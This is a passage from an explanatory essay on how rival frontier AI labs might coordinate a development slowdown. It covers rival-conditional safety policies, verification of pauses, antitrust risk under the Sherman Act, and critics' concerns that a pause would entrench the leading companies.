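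A lab could limit its loss by announcing an end date for its pause. It could also promise to continue the pause only if a named rival joined within, say, a month. Having few rivals helps because the lab can address its offer to particular companies, and the public can see which of them declined.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several labs had already included conditions about their rivals in their safety policies. Some commit the lab to being more careful if its rivals are, while others allow it to be less careful if its rivals are not.

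OpenAI's 2018 charter made an early cooperative commitment. It said OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, whether the company adopted the safeguards could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

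The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also pledged to pause development if its own models reach its "critical" risk level, until it can build better controls.

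A clause that lets a lab relax its safeguards when a rival does is reasonable for one company, but it is fragile when many companies have one, because the least careful developer can release all the others from their commitments. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year, the chance that none does is 81% with two rivals and 59% with five. A promise to join a slowdown can also fail, even if every lab means it, because each may wait for another to start.

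### What the labs' employees asked for

In all, 1,386 employees of competing frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement on this problem. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

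The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask any lab to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want to be able to have one later. The statement is therefore good evidence that people at rival labs see the same problem, but it does little to show that their employers would make sacrifices to solve it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that labs should start designing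 the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved.

### Checking a handful of companies

Verification can change a lab's decision even in a prisoner's dilemma. At 10% risk, Lab A earned 50 by keeping to a joint slowdown and could expect 72 by cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for Lab B to race too and bring Lab A's earnings down to 45. Cheating then stops paying when

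$$72(1-d) + 45d < 50$$

which requires d to be above 81%. Inspectors who usually catch cheats, but only after a year, would be much less useful, since the cheat would have its lead by then.

Checking on developers is manageable when there are few of them. If every lab had to check every other lab, three labs would need six sets of checks and six labs would need 30. A shared team of outside evaluators reduces that to one set per lab. Amodei wants these evaluators to examine training as well as finished models, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh also recommend embedded evaluators, because they help rivals discover a lab's secret progress sooner.

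Chips can also be counted. A few companies design almost all of the advanced ones, and five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so sales and cloud records show where much of it is. The run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier used 100,000 chips for more than a month. A site with that many chips needs over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide.

Proving what the chips are doing is harder. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo and that its inputs have many ordinary uses. Inspectors may struggle to tell reinforcement learning from serving customers, and a lab can improve its methods during a pause through experiments too small to notice. Smuggled chips don't appear in sellers' records, even when those records are honest. The agreement also has to define what counts as slowing down, since a fixed limit on chips or operations allows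 more capability every year.

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. But such verification systems took decades to build, and Anthropic thinks AI developers have much less time. China also has its own reasons to distrust a freeze that keeps it in second place. So far the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline may build some trust, but it doesn't give either country a way to count the other's chips.

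### When competitors agree to stop

In the United States, a joint pause may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat some kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them. Felstead explains that an agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

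He compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then stop work on similar models.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Intermediate |
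| Labs sign a formal agreement with one another | High |

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A lab that slows down by itself avoids this legal risk, an advantage that critics of acting alone tend to leave out.

A safety defense might not succeed in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be the danger. A court might view catastrophic AI risks differently. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials don't object.

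Little more than a week after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed that AI should slow down, a lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration's view was that the companies were protecting their own market position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,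 call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

Short of an exemption, the Justice Department or the FTC could review a specific plan in advance and give an opinion on it, or issue general guidance on safety cooperation. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts for their views. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in such guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, given the engineers' case. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

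Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of danger, the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves. They would also no longer need to trust each other's intentions, though someone would still have to check that they complied.

Three companies can agree to slow down more easily than 30 can, but if those three hold most of the market, a court has more reason to worry that their agreement harms competition.

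### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) fear that a slowdown would strengthen the leading labs just as others are trying to catch up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's fears convenient for crushing competitors.

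A joint pause could save the leading labs money. Most of Anthropic's compute bill goes to research and development. If all the leading labs paused together, each could eventually cut that spending without losing customers to the others, much as members of a cartel save money by competing less. Long-term chip contracts would delay the savings, and regulators could ask the labs to show that they had spent the money on safety work. Even so, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the labs had paused for safety or for profit.

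Whether smaller companies lose from a slowdown depends on what it limits. Expensive licenses and paperwork are hardest on small developers, but a limit on going beyond the current frontier restrains only the developers who have reached it, so the others would catch up sooner. Customers might then get weaker models than they would have had, but from more suppliers.

This reply is a problem for anyone who relies on concentration. If restraint lets followers catch up, the next agreement needs more members, and each added lab might refuse. An agreement lasts longer if it keeps followers out, but in that case the critics are right about entrenchment.

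The other complaint is that if three or four companies decide how fast AI advances, they also decide how soon everyone else gets new medicines or loses their jobs, and nobody elected them. Defenders reply that the expense of frontier compute has already given these companies that power, and they use it when they race as well as when they slow down. A small number of companies is also easier for a government to control. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan says officials did this with few rules and little transparency, so most of the power the companies lost went to those officials.

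Legislation would at least make the rules public. Amodei's November proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. He would leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, and let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz, who finds Anthropic's overall approach woefully inadequate, agrees with him on both points. Both provisions make the proposals less favorable to incumbents than a plain antitrust exemption, because the leading labs would take on new obligations without gaining protection from lawsuits.
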